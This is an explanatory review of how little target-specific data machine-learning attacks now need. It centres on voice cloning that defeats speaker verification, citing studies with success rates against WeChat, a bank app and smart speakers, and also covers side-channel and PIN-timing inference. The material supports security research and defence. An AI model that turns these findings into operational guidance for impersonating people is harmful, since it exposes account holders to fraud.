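# Few-shot learning and the need for victim-specific data in targeted machine-learning attacks

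## What data did an attack on a particular person once require?

A targeted attack is aimed at one chosen person or device. Attackers who use machine learning have often had to collect data from the target first, but the amount needed has fallen a long way in some fields, most plainly in voice imitation. De Leon, Pucher and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of Speaker Verification Security and Detection of HMM-based Synthetic Speech*, built artificial copies of 283 people's voices from recordings that ran from 73 seconds to 27 minutes per person. They decided against another technique because it needed at least an hour. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From One Stolen Utterance*, often got past voice authentication using a single utterance of under 15 seconds.

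Between those two studies, the amount of data an attacker needed from a particular target for an attack on that target to work shrank. Security researchers have no settled name for this need. It is sometimes called the "bootstrapping barrier", but "bootstrapping" already has other meanings in statistics and computing. A plainer name is the "victim-specific data requirement".

### Older ways to borrow a voice

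Before speech synthesis was good enough, an impostor could play back a recording of the victim. This required no model, but the recording had to contain the right words. *Speaker Recognition Anti-Spoofing*, by Evans, Kinnunen and colleagues, reviews an early experiment in which researchers strung together recordings of a speaker saying digits. The share of false identity claims that a speaker-verification system accepted rose from 1% to 89% for male voices and from 5% to 100% for female voices. The usual defense was to prompt the caller for a phrase that the impostor was unlikely to have recorded.

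A human mimic can say anything, and needs talent more than data. The evidence on mimics is thin and contradictory. Evans and colleagues cite one study in which impersonation raised the false acceptance rate from near zero to between 10% and 60%, and another in which professional imitators could not fool the system. Mimics seem to do best when their natural voice resembles the target's.

Speech synthesis removed both limits but required recordings of the target. The commercial systems of the 1990s and 2000s mostly used unit selection, which joins fragments of one person's recorded speech. Copying a particular voice this way took at least an hour of that person's speech, read from a carefully prepared transcript. De Leon and colleagues thought the method "unlikely to be used, in practice" by impostors for that reason. They tested a newer kind of synthesiser, which starts from an average voice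 built from other speakers and adjusts it towards the target with as little as a few minutes of speech. Two voice-checking systems that hardly ever confused one human speaker with another accepted 81.3% and 85.5% of the synthetic voices. The researchers cautioned that for some of the 283 speakers they had more speech than an impostor could realistically collect.

### Four kinds of data

The hour of transcribed speech and the 15-second clip differ in kind as well as in amount. Discussions of these attacks often run together four things:

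- Labelled data from the victim consists of recordings paired with the right answer, such as the sound of a keystroke together with the key that made it. Speech with a matching transcript is also labelled data.
- A reference sample is a short recording or image of the target that the attacker gives to a finished model, with no label beyond whose it is.
- Data from other people or similar devices can come from volunteers, public collections or a purchased copy of the hardware. An attacker can gather it without going near the target, and often a developer has gathered it already.
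- The signal under attack is the recording, trace or timing that holds the secret. It comes from the victim, and the attacker does not know the right answer in advance.

An attack can stop needing labelled data from the victim while still needing everything else it needed before. Work on PINs shows this for keystroke timing. The time between two key presses depends partly on how far apart the keys are, so an attacker can infer something about the digits from the rhythm of typing. From 2001 onwards, most such attacks relied on a statistical model of one user's typing, which the attacker had to train on many timings of that user pressing every possible pair of keys. *When Human Cognitive Modeling Meets PINs* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) replaced this with a model of how practised people type in general, which can be set up with a small amount of typing by anyone, including the attacker. Training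 on the victim's own typing instead improved the success rate by only about 4%.

So the labelled typing had become nearly useless, but the attacker still needed the timing of the victim's actual PIN entry to do better than ordinary guessing. Liu and colleagues concede that their success rate may be too low to put any one person's PIN in imminent danger. The threat they describe comes from trying the method on very many accounts, not from a targeted attack.

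The voice-cloning tools that Wang and colleagues tested needed no training on the victim, but they still needed one utterance from the victim as a reference sample. A photograph can replace that utterance. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can I Hear Your Face?*, generated a synthetic voice from a single photograph of the victim's face, with no voice sample, and fooled commercial authentication systems. That is a real loss of protection for someone who has never spoken in public but has a photograph online, although the attack still requires data about that person.

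Data from others is the least conspicuous of the four, because a model's user may never see it. It has to resemble the victim's data, which is sometimes impossible to arrange. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026), for example, concerns attacks that use an AI chip's power consumption to work out what kind of input the chip is handling. The attacker trains on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and so assumes that the victim's inputs look similar and fall into the same categories. If the victim's task is truly private, finding labels that fit is a separate problem, which the researchers leave unsolved.

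### Imitating, recognising and recovering

How much each kind of data matters depends on what the attacker is after, and three aims need keeping apart.

In voice cloning, an attacker imitates the victim's voice so that a machine or a listener will take a false signal for the victim's. *Hello, It's Me* (Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues, 2021) classes this as spoofing, in which an attacker mimics a voice to steal an identity. It is impersonation rather than inference in the strict sense, because the attacker learns no hidden fact about the victim, at least until the fake voice gains access to an account. There is also no signal under attack, since the attacker produces the signal. The face-to-voice work of Jiang and colleagues comes closest to inference, because the model has to predict a voice without a recording of it, but the purpose is still impersonation.

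In biometric identification, an attacker has a trace of an unknown person, such as a face in a crowd or a typing rhythm, and tries to recognize whose it is. This requires at least one reference sample from each person who might be the match. Legitimate systems also need reference samples, but they collect them with the person's cooperation, which an attacker doesn't have. For example, when Wenger and colleagues tested Microsoft's speaker recognition service, it enrolled each speaker from 20 seconds of speech.

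People use the word "biometric" for attacks with either aim, which causes some confusion. Unlocking a phone with a fake face is imitation, even though the phone does the recognising, while picking one protester out of a photograph is recognition. We can infer only a little about one from progress on the other.

A side channel is information that leaks from how a device or person operates. *Investigating Efficient Deep Learning Architectures For Side-Channel Attacks on AES* (2023) lists timing, power consumption, electromagnetic emissions and sound among the sources. In a side-channel attack, the attacker tries to use this information to recover what the person or device is processing, such as a PIN, a secret key or the name of a web page. Because the leak comes from the implementation, an algorithm that is secure in theory can still fail on a particular chip.

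To recover information from a victim's signal, an attacker must capture that signal, but the training data can come from elsewhere. *Systematic Classification of Side-Channel Attacks* (2016), a survey of attacks on mobile devices, distinguishes a training phase, in which the attacker learns what known events look like, from an attack phase, in which the attacker observes the victim. Training can take place on the victim's device or offline in a dedicated environment, and only training on the victim's device requires labelled data specific to the victim. Profiled attacks on chips train on a copy of the target device, so they had already moved much of the data collection away from the victim before few-shot methods appeared.

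### Why a data requirement could count as protection

A threat model is a designer's set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, has and can do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Access to recordings of a particular person fits most naturally under capabilities.

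Designers also use threat models to decide what they will not defend against. Eric Rescorla's *SSL and TLS*, a textbook on the protocols that encrypt web traffic, explains that a team trying to counter every possible threat ends in deadlock. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, limited its own threat model in 2003. According to the IETF's *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model*, the 2003 model assumes that the attacker has almost complete control of the communications channel but that the computers at either end have not been compromised. The model mostly left out compromised computers because defending them seemed extraordinarily difficult.

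A large data requirement can justify the same kind of exclusion. If an attack works only with an hour of transcribed speech from the victim, a designer may reasonably focus on other attacks. De Leon and colleagues left unit selection out of their tests for this reason. Evans and colleagues later made the same judgement, though not independently, as De Leon was one of them. Their second reason was that they thought the older synthesis methods could not reproduce the speaker-specific qualities that a voice checker measures.

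Requiring data from the victim protects people because an attacker must do substantial work for the first victim and repeat it for each new one. Liu and colleagues stress this repetition in the older PIN attacks, which required collecting new data and training a new model for every victim. A method that trains once on other people's data removes the repeated work, even if it is no more effective against any single person.

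An attacker's need for data on the target is weaker protection than a secret key. It depends on how much of that data is already in circulation, and a broadcaster with hundreds of hours of archived speech always had little of this protection. As early as 2012, De Leon and colleagues noted that other researchers had built a high-quality synthetic voice from internet audio with background noise and different microphones. The protection also depends on the attacker's tools, which the defender does not control. A bank can leave its voice checker unchanged for five years and find that attackers no longer need as much data as it assumed.

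A designer who wants to claim that a system is secure should assume a strong attacker, but a researcher who wants to demonstrate a danger assumes a weak one, because if a weak attacker succeeds, stronger ones would too. Wenger and colleagues allowed their attacker less than five minutes of the victim's speech and only publicly available tools. Wang and colleagues went further and assumed an attacker with no skill in adjusting the result by hand.

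A result can also change when only the assumption about the attacker changes. The 2026 work on AI chips included a defence that disturbs the leaked signal by a fixed, public rule. At its strongest setting, the defence limited one attack model to 45.5% accuracy. When the researchers assumed that the attacker knew the rule and retrained the model accordingly, its accuracy rose to 56.5%. They did not claim that the defence was secure against such an attacker.

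### Pretrained, few-shot and zero-shot

A pretrained model is one already trained on data from many other people or devices. Few-shot adaptation means fitting such a model to a new person or device with a handful of examples. Zero-shot use means applying the model to a new target without further training, although the user may still supply a reference sample.

In machine learning generally, "zero-shot" tends to mean that the model has had no examples of the category in question. In voice cloning, a "zero-shot" attack can still use a recording of the victim. Wenger and colleagues use the term for any system that needs less than five minutes of target speech. Wang and colleagues use it when the victim was absent from the model's training data, but their attacker still has an utterance from the victim.

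The two groups describe the same tools differently. Wang and colleagues write that the systems in the 2021 study required a few minutes of the victim's data "for adaptation". Wenger and colleagues report that they used two already trained models without modifying them. By their account, the speech served as a reference sample rather than as training data. They report that one of the models needs only five seconds of speech, and that their standard test supplied between 30 and 120 seconds.

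Much of the apparent disagreement over how much speech is needed to clone a voice comes from confusing the speech used to train a cloning system with the speech given to it as a reference. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) refers to "minimal training data", which could mean either. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) gives the amount as a few minutes, a year after the one-utterance study, but its researchers trained cloning systems on their Mandarin speakers. Their figure can be right even if a few seconds of speech are enough for a reference.

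In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026), a pretrained model receives a small set of labelled examples alongside a new, unlabelled signal and makes its prediction without retraining. By the definitions above, this method falls between few-shot and zero-shot. The attacker collects far fewer labelled examples than before, but still needs some, along with the new signal.

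## Why does a pretrained model need so few examples of a new person?

Human voices vary within limits, and so do faces, typing rhythms and chips of the same design. A model trained on many people has learned what they have in common and the main ways they differ. Finding where a new person falls within that range takes far less data than modeling the person from scratch.

Statisticians used this idea long before neural networks. Efron (2010), in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, contrasts direct evidence about a case with indirect evidence, which comes from "the experience of others". In his main example, the statistician Carl Morris noted the batting averages (hits divided by attempts) of 18 baseball players early in the 1970 season, when each had batted 45 times. The James–Stein estimator forecasts each player's average for the rest of the season by moving his average so far about four-fifths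 of the way towards the group average of 0.265. Its total squared error was less than a third of the error from using each player's own average unchanged. After only 45 attempts, much of the difference between players was luck, and the other 17 averages helped in estimating how much.

### The adaptation formula

Reynolds, Quatieri and Dunn (2000), in *Speaker Verification Using Adapted Gaussian Mixture Models*, applied the same reasoning to voices. Their system, built at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, judges whether a particular person spoke a given recording. They first trained a "universal background model" on speech from many people. The model describes speech as 2,048 overlapping clusters, which correspond loosely to broad classes of speech sound. Two hours of speech were enough to train it, one from men and one from women. To enrol a new speaker, the system moves the centre of each cluster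 towards that speaker's own speech:

new mean = a × sample mean + (1 − a) × population mean, where a = n / (n + r)

Here n is the amount of the speaker's data in the cluster, counted in short slices of sound taken every hundredth of a second. The constant r sets how much data is needed to outweigh the population mean. Reynolds and colleagues used r = 16 and found that values from 8 to 20 worked about equally well. If the speaker has not made a sound that belongs to the cluster, n and a are both zero and the cluster stays at the population mean. With r = 16, the speaker's data and the population mean have equal weight after 16 slices, or about a sixth of a second of that sound. After 144 slices, the speaker's data has 90% of the weight.

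Because the system applies the formula to each cluster separately, sounds missing from a short recording do little harm. The researchers examined 38 speaker models, each adapted with two minutes of speech, and found that 24% of the clusters in the men's models and 13% in the women's had not moved at all. If a sound from one of these clusters occurs in a later recording, it counts neither for nor against the speaker, because the speaker's model and the background model are identical there. A model trained only on the speaker's two minutes would fit the unfamiliar sound badly, and the poor fit would wrongly count as evidence of an impostor.

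Keeping the average for every unheard sound is safe but wastes information, because the way a person says one vowel helps predict how they say another. Kuhn, Nguyen and colleagues (1999), in *Fast speaker adaptation using "a priori" knowledge*, used these links by taking complete models of many speakers and extracting the main directions in which the models differed. They called these directions eigenvoices and described each new speaker as a combination of them. In Lucey and Chen's (2003) *Improved Speaker Verification through Probabilistic Subspace Adaptation*, adapting every cluster in the voice model meant estimating 2,080 numbers, compared with between 20 and 80 for the reduced description.

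Lucey and Chen built their background model from 100 people and tested it on 100 others, using small random sets of spoken digits. With very few digits, the reduced description worked best when the system also used information about how widely people vary along each direction. Without that information, 80 directions gave worse results than 20, because there was too little speech to estimate all 80. Even with plentiful speech, the reduced description's estimates do not converge on those from ordinary training on the speaker, whereas estimates from the formula above do.

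By the time of *Eigenvoice Speaker Adaptation with Minimal Data for Statistical Speech Synthesis Systems* (2014), speech synthesisers could also adapt to a new speaker with a couple of minutes of data, and researchers were aiming for a few seconds.

### A worked example

Suppose we want to estimate one feature of a person's voice, in arbitrary units. Each recording gives the true value plus noise with a variance of 100, so a single recording is typically off by about 10 units. The noise includes everything that changes between recordings, such as the words, the speaker's mood and the room. We want an estimate with an error variance of 1.

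If we know nothing about other people, we can only average the new person's recordings. Averaging n recordings divides the variance by n, so we need 100 recordings.

Now suppose we know that the feature varies across the population with a variance of 1.25, and that both the feature and the noise follow normal distributions. Anderson (2019), in a university lecture, gives the standard rule for combining the two sources:

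1 / error variance = 1 / population variance + n / noise variance

The left side has to reach 1. The population contributes 1/1.25 = 0.8 before we record anything, so the recordings have to contribute the remaining 0.2. Solving n/100 = 0.2 gives n = 20.

Finally, suppose a pretrained model supplies features that respond less to the words and the room, which cuts the noise variance to 5. Then n/5 = 0.2, and one recording is enough.

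| Recordings needed | Noise variance 100 | Noise variance 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known about the population | 100 | 5 |
| Population variance of 1.25 known | 20 | 1 |

Better features cut the number of recordings needed 20-fold in this example, compared with 5-fold for knowledge of the population. The example also favours population knowledge, because guessing the population mean for everybody, with no recordings, already gives an error variance of 1.25, and we asked for only slightly better. In the noisy case, knowing the population replaces 80 recordings, whatever accuracy we want. That is most of the recordings needed for a rough estimate, but for an error variance of 0.1 it would reduce the requirement only from 1,000 recordings to 920. An attack that needs only a rough likeness therefore gains much more from a population model than one that needs an exact copy.

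This is the same arithmetic as in the adaptation formula. *The Normal Model*, a set of notes on Bayesian statistics, gives the weight on a person's own data as n / (n + κ), where κ corresponds to r and equals the noise variance divided by the population variance. In the example, κ is 80 with the noisy features and 4 with the better ones.

Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, proved a result about how much good features can save. They studied models that predict a number from d raw measurements, when only k combinations of those measurements matter and k is much smaller than d. A model trained from scratch on n examples has an error that shrinks in proportion to d/n. If the model first learns the useful combinations from T related tasks with m examples each, the error on the new task shrinks in proportion to

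dk / (mT) + k / n

Data from other people shrinks the first term, and only the second depends on the target's data. If 1,000 measurements reduce to 10 useful features, and there is ample data from other people, the new task needs roughly a hundredth of the examples it would need if learned from scratch. The proof assumes that the same features suit the new task, that the earlier tasks are varied enough to reveal all k features, and that their inputs cover the kinds of input in the new task.

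### People far from the average

Suppose a person's true value is 5 units above the population mean, and we use the better features. After one recording, a = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The recording is on average 5 units above the mean, but the estimate keeps only a fifth of that difference, so on average it is 1 unit above the mean and 4 units too low. The error variance of 1 that we calculated earlier is an average over the whole population, so the estimate for this person can be much worse than it suggests.

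Five units is about 4.5 standard deviations, and if the normal distribution is right, fewer than one person in 100,000 is that far from the mean. For the nearly 99% of people within about 2.7 units of the mean, combining one recording with the population model gives a smaller expected squared error than using the recording alone. Beyond that distance, combining them gives a larger error. With the population model, the person at 5 units would need 16 recordings to bring the average offset down to 1, whereas averaging 5 of their own recordings without the model would bring the typical error down to 1.

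Real people and devices need not follow a normal distribution, and a training set can leave out whole groups. A speaker whose accent is missing from the training data may be far from the average the model learned, even if the accent is common. This is the main reason to expect few-shot attacks to do worse on atypical people and devices when the goal is to estimate or copy them. An unusual person can, however, be easier to recognize, because there are fewer people to confuse them with.

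Efron calls this the "Clemente problem", after Roberto Clemente, the best hitter among the 18 players. Clemente's early average was 0.400. The James–Stein estimate lowered it to 0.294, and he hit 0.346 over the rest of the season. The estimate was 0.052 too low and his early average was 0.054 too high, so the other players' data barely improved the estimate for Clemente, although it greatly improved the estimates for the group as a whole. Thurman Munson, another star, had started badly at 0.178. The estimate raised this to 0.247, much closer to the 0.316 he hit afterwards.

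Pericchi and Pérez (2025), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, trace the problem to the assumptions behind the usual method, which moves everyone's estimate towards the mean by the same proportion. Assuming a larger population variance doesn't solve it, because estimates for ordinary players then move less too. They instead assume a distribution with heavier tails, which makes extreme values less surprising. Estimates for players near the average then move about as much as before, while estimates for players far from it stay closer to their own records. On the baseball data, this reduced the prediction error by up to 7%. The method helps only when the data shows that a person is exceptional, and a reading 5 units from the mean doesn't show that if a single reading is typically off by 10.

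### Four ways to use a few examples

Modern systems put population knowledge to work in several ways, and they differ in what they still require from the target.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input, such as a photograph or a recording. In *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) trained a network to place the embeddings of examples from the same class close together and those from different classes far apart. For a new class, their system averages the embeddings of the few labelled examples to get a "prototype", then assigns each new input to the class with the nearest prototype. *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification* (2018) points out that all the learned parameters are in the embedding function. Adding a new class, such as a person, therefore requires no further training.

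Snell and colleagues tested this on handwritten characters that were absent from the training data. Given one example each of 20 characters, the system identified further examples correctly 96.0% of the time, and with five examples each, 98.9%. Photographs of objects were much harder. With only five classes, accuracy was 49.4% after one example of each and 68.2% after five, compared with 20% for guessing. In the terms of the worked example, the whole benefit comes from better features. The prototype is a plain average of the examples, without adjusting towards the population average, so if the only photograph is unrepresentative, the prototype is too.

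Like any form of recognition, this route still needs a reference sample from every candidate. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) notes that prototypical networks do not readily apply outside supervised learning, where examples come with labels. Snell and colleagues did, however, compute a class's prototype from a description of the class instead of from examples. Jiang and colleagues similarly replaced one kind of information about the target with another when they made synthetic voices from photographs.

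A generator produces new speech or images and can be conditioned on a reference sample from a new person. In voice cloning, the system typically reduces the sample to an embedding and passes it to the generator with the text to be spoken. The generator has learned from many speakers how such embeddings correspond to voices, so it needs neither a transcript of the sample nor further training. The two models that Wenger and colleagues tested worked this way.

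The attacker still needs a sample clear enough to show what is distinctive about the target. A few seconds of calm speech contain little evidence of how the target laughs or shouts, so the generator fills the gaps with what is typical of similar voices. If the training data included no similar voices, the result may sound like someone else.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples from the target, changing its parameters. It can capture habits that a single embedding misses, but it needs more data, usually with labels such as a transcript. The model may also overfit, learning quirks of the few examples instead of the person. Snell and colleagues expected that simply retraining a classifier on a few examples would overfit severely. Developers can limit overfitting by training briefly or by allowing only a few parameters to change. The older adaptation formula has a similar effect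 because it keeps each cluster near the population mean until there is enough data.

Sometimes an attacker can collect plenty of recordings from the target but doesn't know the right label for each one. A model trained on other people can predict the labels, and the attacker can then train on the predictions that look most reliable. Reynolds and colleagues' system already did a simple form of this. It needed no transcript of a new speaker's two minutes of speech, because the background model estimated which cluster each slice of sound belonged to.

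Training a model on its own guesses replaces labelled data with a larger amount of unlabelled data from the same target, but it depends on the first guesses being mostly right. If the model consistently confuses two keys on an unfamiliar keyboard, this training will reinforce the mistake, and a high confidence score doesn't rule that out. To detect the mistake reliably, an attacker needs some correct labels or an outside check, such as whether the recovered text makes sense.

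### When the new data is different

All four routes assume that the target resembles the data behind the model. Domain shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. It can arise because the person is unusual or because the recording conditions have changed. Reynolds and colleagues tested speaker recognition on calls from the same phone number as the speaker's training speech, calls from a different number with the same type of microphone, and calls with a different type of microphone. Accuracy dropped considerably at each step, even after they corrected for the microphone type. They called the same-number results "very optimistic" because the familiar microphone was helping the system recognise the speaker. For the same reason, testing an attack only on the device that supplied its training data can overstate how well it works. Researchers have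 measured comparable losses on unseen keyboards and between individual chips.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how bad such losses can be. They define a domain as a distribution of inputs together with a rule that gives the right label for each input. The training data comes from a source domain, and the model is used in a target domain. For any classifier that chooses between two labels, they proved that

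ε(T) ≤ ε(S) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

In words, the error rate on the target is at most the sum of three things:

- ε(S) is the classifier's error rate on the source.
- d(S, T) measures how different the inputs from the two domains look to the kind of classifier in use. It is zero if they look the same, and its largest possible value is 2.
- λ is the combined error, on source and target together, of the single classifier that does best across both. It is small if one rule can work well in both places.

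Suppose a classifier makes errors on 2% of the source data, half the distance is 0.10 and λ is 0.05. Its error rate on the target is then at most 17%. In practice an attacker or researcher has to estimate the distance from samples, which adds a term to the bound that shrinks as the samples grow.

The distance does not depend on labels. Ben-David and colleagues approximated it by training a second classifier to tell unlabelled source inputs from unlabelled target inputs. The harder the two are to separate, the smaller the distance. An attacker who has only unlabelled recordings of the victim can therefore learn something about how well a borrowed model will transfer.

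The attacker cannot learn λ in this way. Two keyboards could produce the same range of sounds but with the sounds for J and K swapped. The recordings would look identical as a whole, so the distance would be zero, yet a model trained on the first keyboard would mislabel both keys on the second. Only labelled typing from the second keyboard, or something that does the same job, would reveal the swap. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ accurately would not need to borrow a model. They assumed that λ was negligible in their own experiments, which was reasonable because those experiments concerned product reviews, and words of praise mean much the same whatever the product.

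The bound is also only an upper limit on error. When it is small, the borrowed classifier must work well on average over the target domain, though it may still fail on particular inputs. A large bound doesn't prove that a defender is safe, because the classifier may still work perfectly well. The bound is often too loose to be informative. When the researchers treated clothing reviews as the target and book or DVD reviews as the source, the distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of guessing. The theorem also concerns classifiers, so it doesn't directly predict how convincing a cloned voice will be.

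The experiments were more useful for showing the direction of the effects. Classifiers trained on reviews of more distant kinds of product made more errors on clothing reviews, as the theory predicts. Ben-David and colleagues also calculated how much weight to give a small amount of target data against a large amount of source data. With values chosen to resemble their review data, their analysis favours ignoring the source data entirely once there are more than about 3,130 labelled target reviews, even if the supply of source data is infinite. Below that number, source data can help if there is enough of it, and the best weight on the target data falls as the source collection grows.

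## How much recorded speech does voice cloning need?

By 2018, researchers could copy a voice from a few seconds of speech, although the copies sounded only moderately like the target. The amount of speech needed has changed little since then, but the likeness has improved a great deal. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* dates the drop "from hours of recording to seconds" to the early 2020s, by which time good cloning tools were widely available.

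### From 20 hours to three seconds

The first neural speech synthesisers learned one voice at a time and needed about 20 hours of recordings, according to *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (Arık, Chen and colleagues, 2018). A model that learned 108 voices together needed about 20 minutes from each speaker. In 2012, De Leon and colleagues' older kind of synthesiser could work with only a few minutes. The neural models could speak only in voices from their training data, so an attacker would have had to train one on recordings of the target.

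Arık and colleagues at Baidu trained a model on 2,484 speakers and then cloned 108 people it had never encountered, using one to ten clips of each. The clips were typically about three seconds long. One method fine-tuned the model on the new speaker's clips and required transcripts, while another computed an embedding from the audio alone. Listeners rated each clone's similarity to its target on a four-point scale. Pairs of real recordings scored 3.91 when they came from the same person and 1.52 when they came from different people. Clones from a single clip scored between 2.48 and 2.66, a little under halfway between those two scores. With ten clips, the best method reached 3.16.

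In the same year, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, cloned voices from about five seconds of speech, with no transcript or fine-tuning. The clones sounded more like the target when the model had trained on that person's speech. On a five-point similarity scale, clones of speakers from the training data scored 4.22, while clones of other speakers scored 3.28. For comparison, two real recordings of one person scored 4.67, and two different people of the same gender scored 2.25.

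More speech from the target did not close this gap. The score for unfamiliar speakers rose from 2.85 with one second of speech to 3.31 with three, then levelled off. Jia and colleagues thought the embedding was too small to hold the extra detail. More speech from other people did help. On a second collection of voices, the score for unfamiliar speakers rose from 2.43 to 3.03 when the researchers trained the embedding network on 18,000 people instead of 2,400. Even so, they judged that the clones resembled their targets, but "not well enough to be confusable with a real speaker".

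A Microsoft team took the same approach much further with VALL-E, introduced in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). (The team has no members in common with the Wang and colleagues who ran the 2025 study of one-utterance attacks.) VALL-E converts speech into a sequence of codes and predicts the next code much as a language model predicts the next word. The user supplies three seconds of the target's speech, and the model continues in the same voice with new words. It was trained on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks from about 7,000 speakers, none of whom appeared in the tests.

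In a test with only six listeners, VALL-E's clones of 40 audiobook readers scored 4.38 out of 5 for similarity, against 4.5 for real recordings and 3.45 for the best earlier system. On a collection with more varied accents, the clones scored 3.81 and real recordings 4.29. The Microsoft team took this as a sign that 60,000 hours of training speech still did not cover accented speakers well. Unlike the 2018 system, VALL-E benefited from longer samples. Its score on an automatic measure of similarity rose from 0.382 with three seconds of speech to 0.484 with ten, while the score for real recordings rose from 0.546 to 0.620.

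VALL-E needs a transcript of the three-second clip, so unlike the 2018 Google system, it uses labelled data as defined in the first section. This hardly matters in practice, because anyone who can hear the clip can transcribe it. *VALL-E 2* (2024), whose full title includes the phrase "human parity", takes the same inputs.

### Tests against commercial systems in 2021

Similarity scores don't show whether a clone would get past a real voice checker. Wenger and colleagues tested this with a public version of the Google design and a second system that converts one person's speech into another's voice. They first repeated a 2015 attack that used an older synthesiser. The attack still fooled the older voice checkers in at least 90% of attempts, but it succeeded in at most 11.1% against Microsoft's speaker recognition service and never against Resemblyzer, a widely used open-source checker. The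 neural clones therefore had to fool better checkers than the 2015 attack originally did.

None of the 90 targets had been in the Google-style model's training data. Wang and colleagues state that the cloning models in earlier studies had already been trained on their victims' speech, which is wrong for this model. It may be partly right for the conversion system, which was trained on the collection that supplied 20 of the targets. That system got past Microsoft's service in 14.5% of attempts for those speakers and in no attempts for a group of audiobook readers.

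The attack success rate is the share of individual attempts that succeed. The victim compromise rate is the share of targets against whom at least one of a fixed number of attempts succeeds, and it is usually much higher. Against Microsoft's service, the Google-style clones had attack success rates of 29.5% and 21.5% on two collections of speakers, but at least one of ten clones worked for 62.5% of the targets.

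Wenger and colleagues also asked 14 volunteers to play clones of their own voices to WeChat, a Chinese messaging and payment app, and to Amazon's Alexa. Nine of them got into their WeChat accounts, though on average only 1.33 of each person's six clones worked, or about 22%. Alexa accepted at least two of seven cloned commands from every volunteer. However, in a few tests it also accepted a different person's real voice, so its voice check was weak even without cloning.

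These attacks needed more speech than the five seconds quoted for the Google-style model. Success rates were low with fewer than five utterances and stopped rising before ten, the number the researchers used in their standard test.

### One utterance and 7,200 voices

Wang and colleagues ran a much larger test with newer systems. They took one utterance of under 15 seconds from each of 7,200 people and produced 469,844 cloned recordings. Three of their five cloning systems turn text into speech, and two convert existing speech into the target's voice. They tested the clones on three open-source voice checkers, WeChat, a national bank's app, a commercial service from the Chinese company iFLYTEK, two smart speakers and 30 human listeners.

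The table gives the best result that any of the cloning systems achieved against each voice checker.

| Voice checker | People cloned | Attack success rate | Victim compromise rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecapa (open source) | 7,182 | 91.37% | 98.62% in 10 attempts |
| ResNet (open source) | 7,182 | 96.59% | 99.36% in 10 attempts |
| Resemblyzer (open source) | 7,182 | 86.39% | 96.73% in 10 attempts |
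| iFLYTEK (commercial) | 469 | 81.05% | 98.51% in 10 attempts |
| WeChat | 18 | 30.00% | 80.56% in 10 attempts |
| Bank app | 18 | 45.37% | 69.45% in 3 attempts |

Wang and colleagues call 45.37% the bank's victim compromise rate in their introduction, but they list it in their results table as the success rate per attempt. The larger figure, 69.45%, is the share of customers whose accounts an attacker could have reached within three tries if the voice check were the only obstacle.

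The text-to-speech systems did far better than the conversion systems, whose success rate per attempt never reached 50% against any of these checkers. Smart speakers were the easiest targets. The best system's clones got both devices to identify the attacker as the owner and reveal private information every time. They also completed a purchase every time on Alibaba's speaker and in 83.33% of attempts on Amazon's.

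The bank asks for a new random string of digits at each login, which hinders attackers who replay recordings but not those who synthesise speech. WeChat uses the same digits every time, but a smaller share of attempts against it succeeded.

Results on WeChat can also be roughly compared with those from 2021. Wenger and colleagues succeeded in about 22% of attempts using 20 recorded sentences per person, while Wang and colleagues succeeded in between 24.17% and 30.00% using one utterance. The small rise means little because the volunteers were different and WeChat may have changed its checker in between. The clearer change is that attackers could get about the same result with much less speech.

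### Some people are harder to clone

Some voices evidently got through repeatedly, while others hardly ever did. If every attempt had the same chance of success against everyone, three attempts at 45.37% would compromise about 84% of the bank's customers, but the actual figure was 69.45%. The gap is wider for WeChat. On the same assumption, the cloning system that succeeded in 30.00% of attempts would have compromised 97% of victims within ten, but it compromised 57.36%. A second system compromised 80.56% despite a lower success rate per attempt, 24.17%.

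Accent seems to account for part of this, though not consistently. One text-to-speech system succeeded against the Ecapa checker in 91.37% of attempts overall, but in only 58.71% for 31 speakers of Nigerian English. Against ResNet the two figures were almost equal, and against iFLYTEK the success rate was higher for the Nigerian speakers (94.84%) than overall (77.21%). The outcome depends on how well both the cloning model and the voice checker handle the accent. An unusual voice is not dependable protection, because a checker trained on few similar voices may have trouble telling them apart, including a poor clone from its target.

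Sex and age matter less than they once seemed to. Wenger and colleagues found that clones of women got past Microsoft's service far more often than clones of men (47.3% versus 7.8% in one dataset). But Wang and colleagues studied 7,047 speakers and found no statistically significant difference between men and women. Success was somewhat lower for older people, but the largest gap, between teenagers and people in their seventies, was under 6 percentage points.

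Whether the cloning model was trained on the speaker's voice also matters. Wang and colleagues intended to test only voices that the models had not been trained on, but some of their speakers came from collections used in training. One conversion system succeeded against Ecapa in 71.53% of attempts for speakers from its own training collection, and in 11.23% overall. The overlap may not explain the whole difference, because the same system also did well on ten speakers from outside its training data whose recordings were very clean. The main results do not depend on this overlap. One text-to-speech system was trained on audiobooks from the same source as one of the test collections. It succeeded about as often with the readers in that collection (82.45%) as with a large group of volunteers from another source (80.22%).

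### Shorter and noisier samples

Using 2,418 audiobook readers, Wang and colleagues varied the length of the sample and measured the attack success rate.

| Length of sample | 5 s | 10 s | 15 s | 20 s | 25 s | 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 64.64% | 75.64% | 80.11% | 83.62% | 82.92% | 84.62% |
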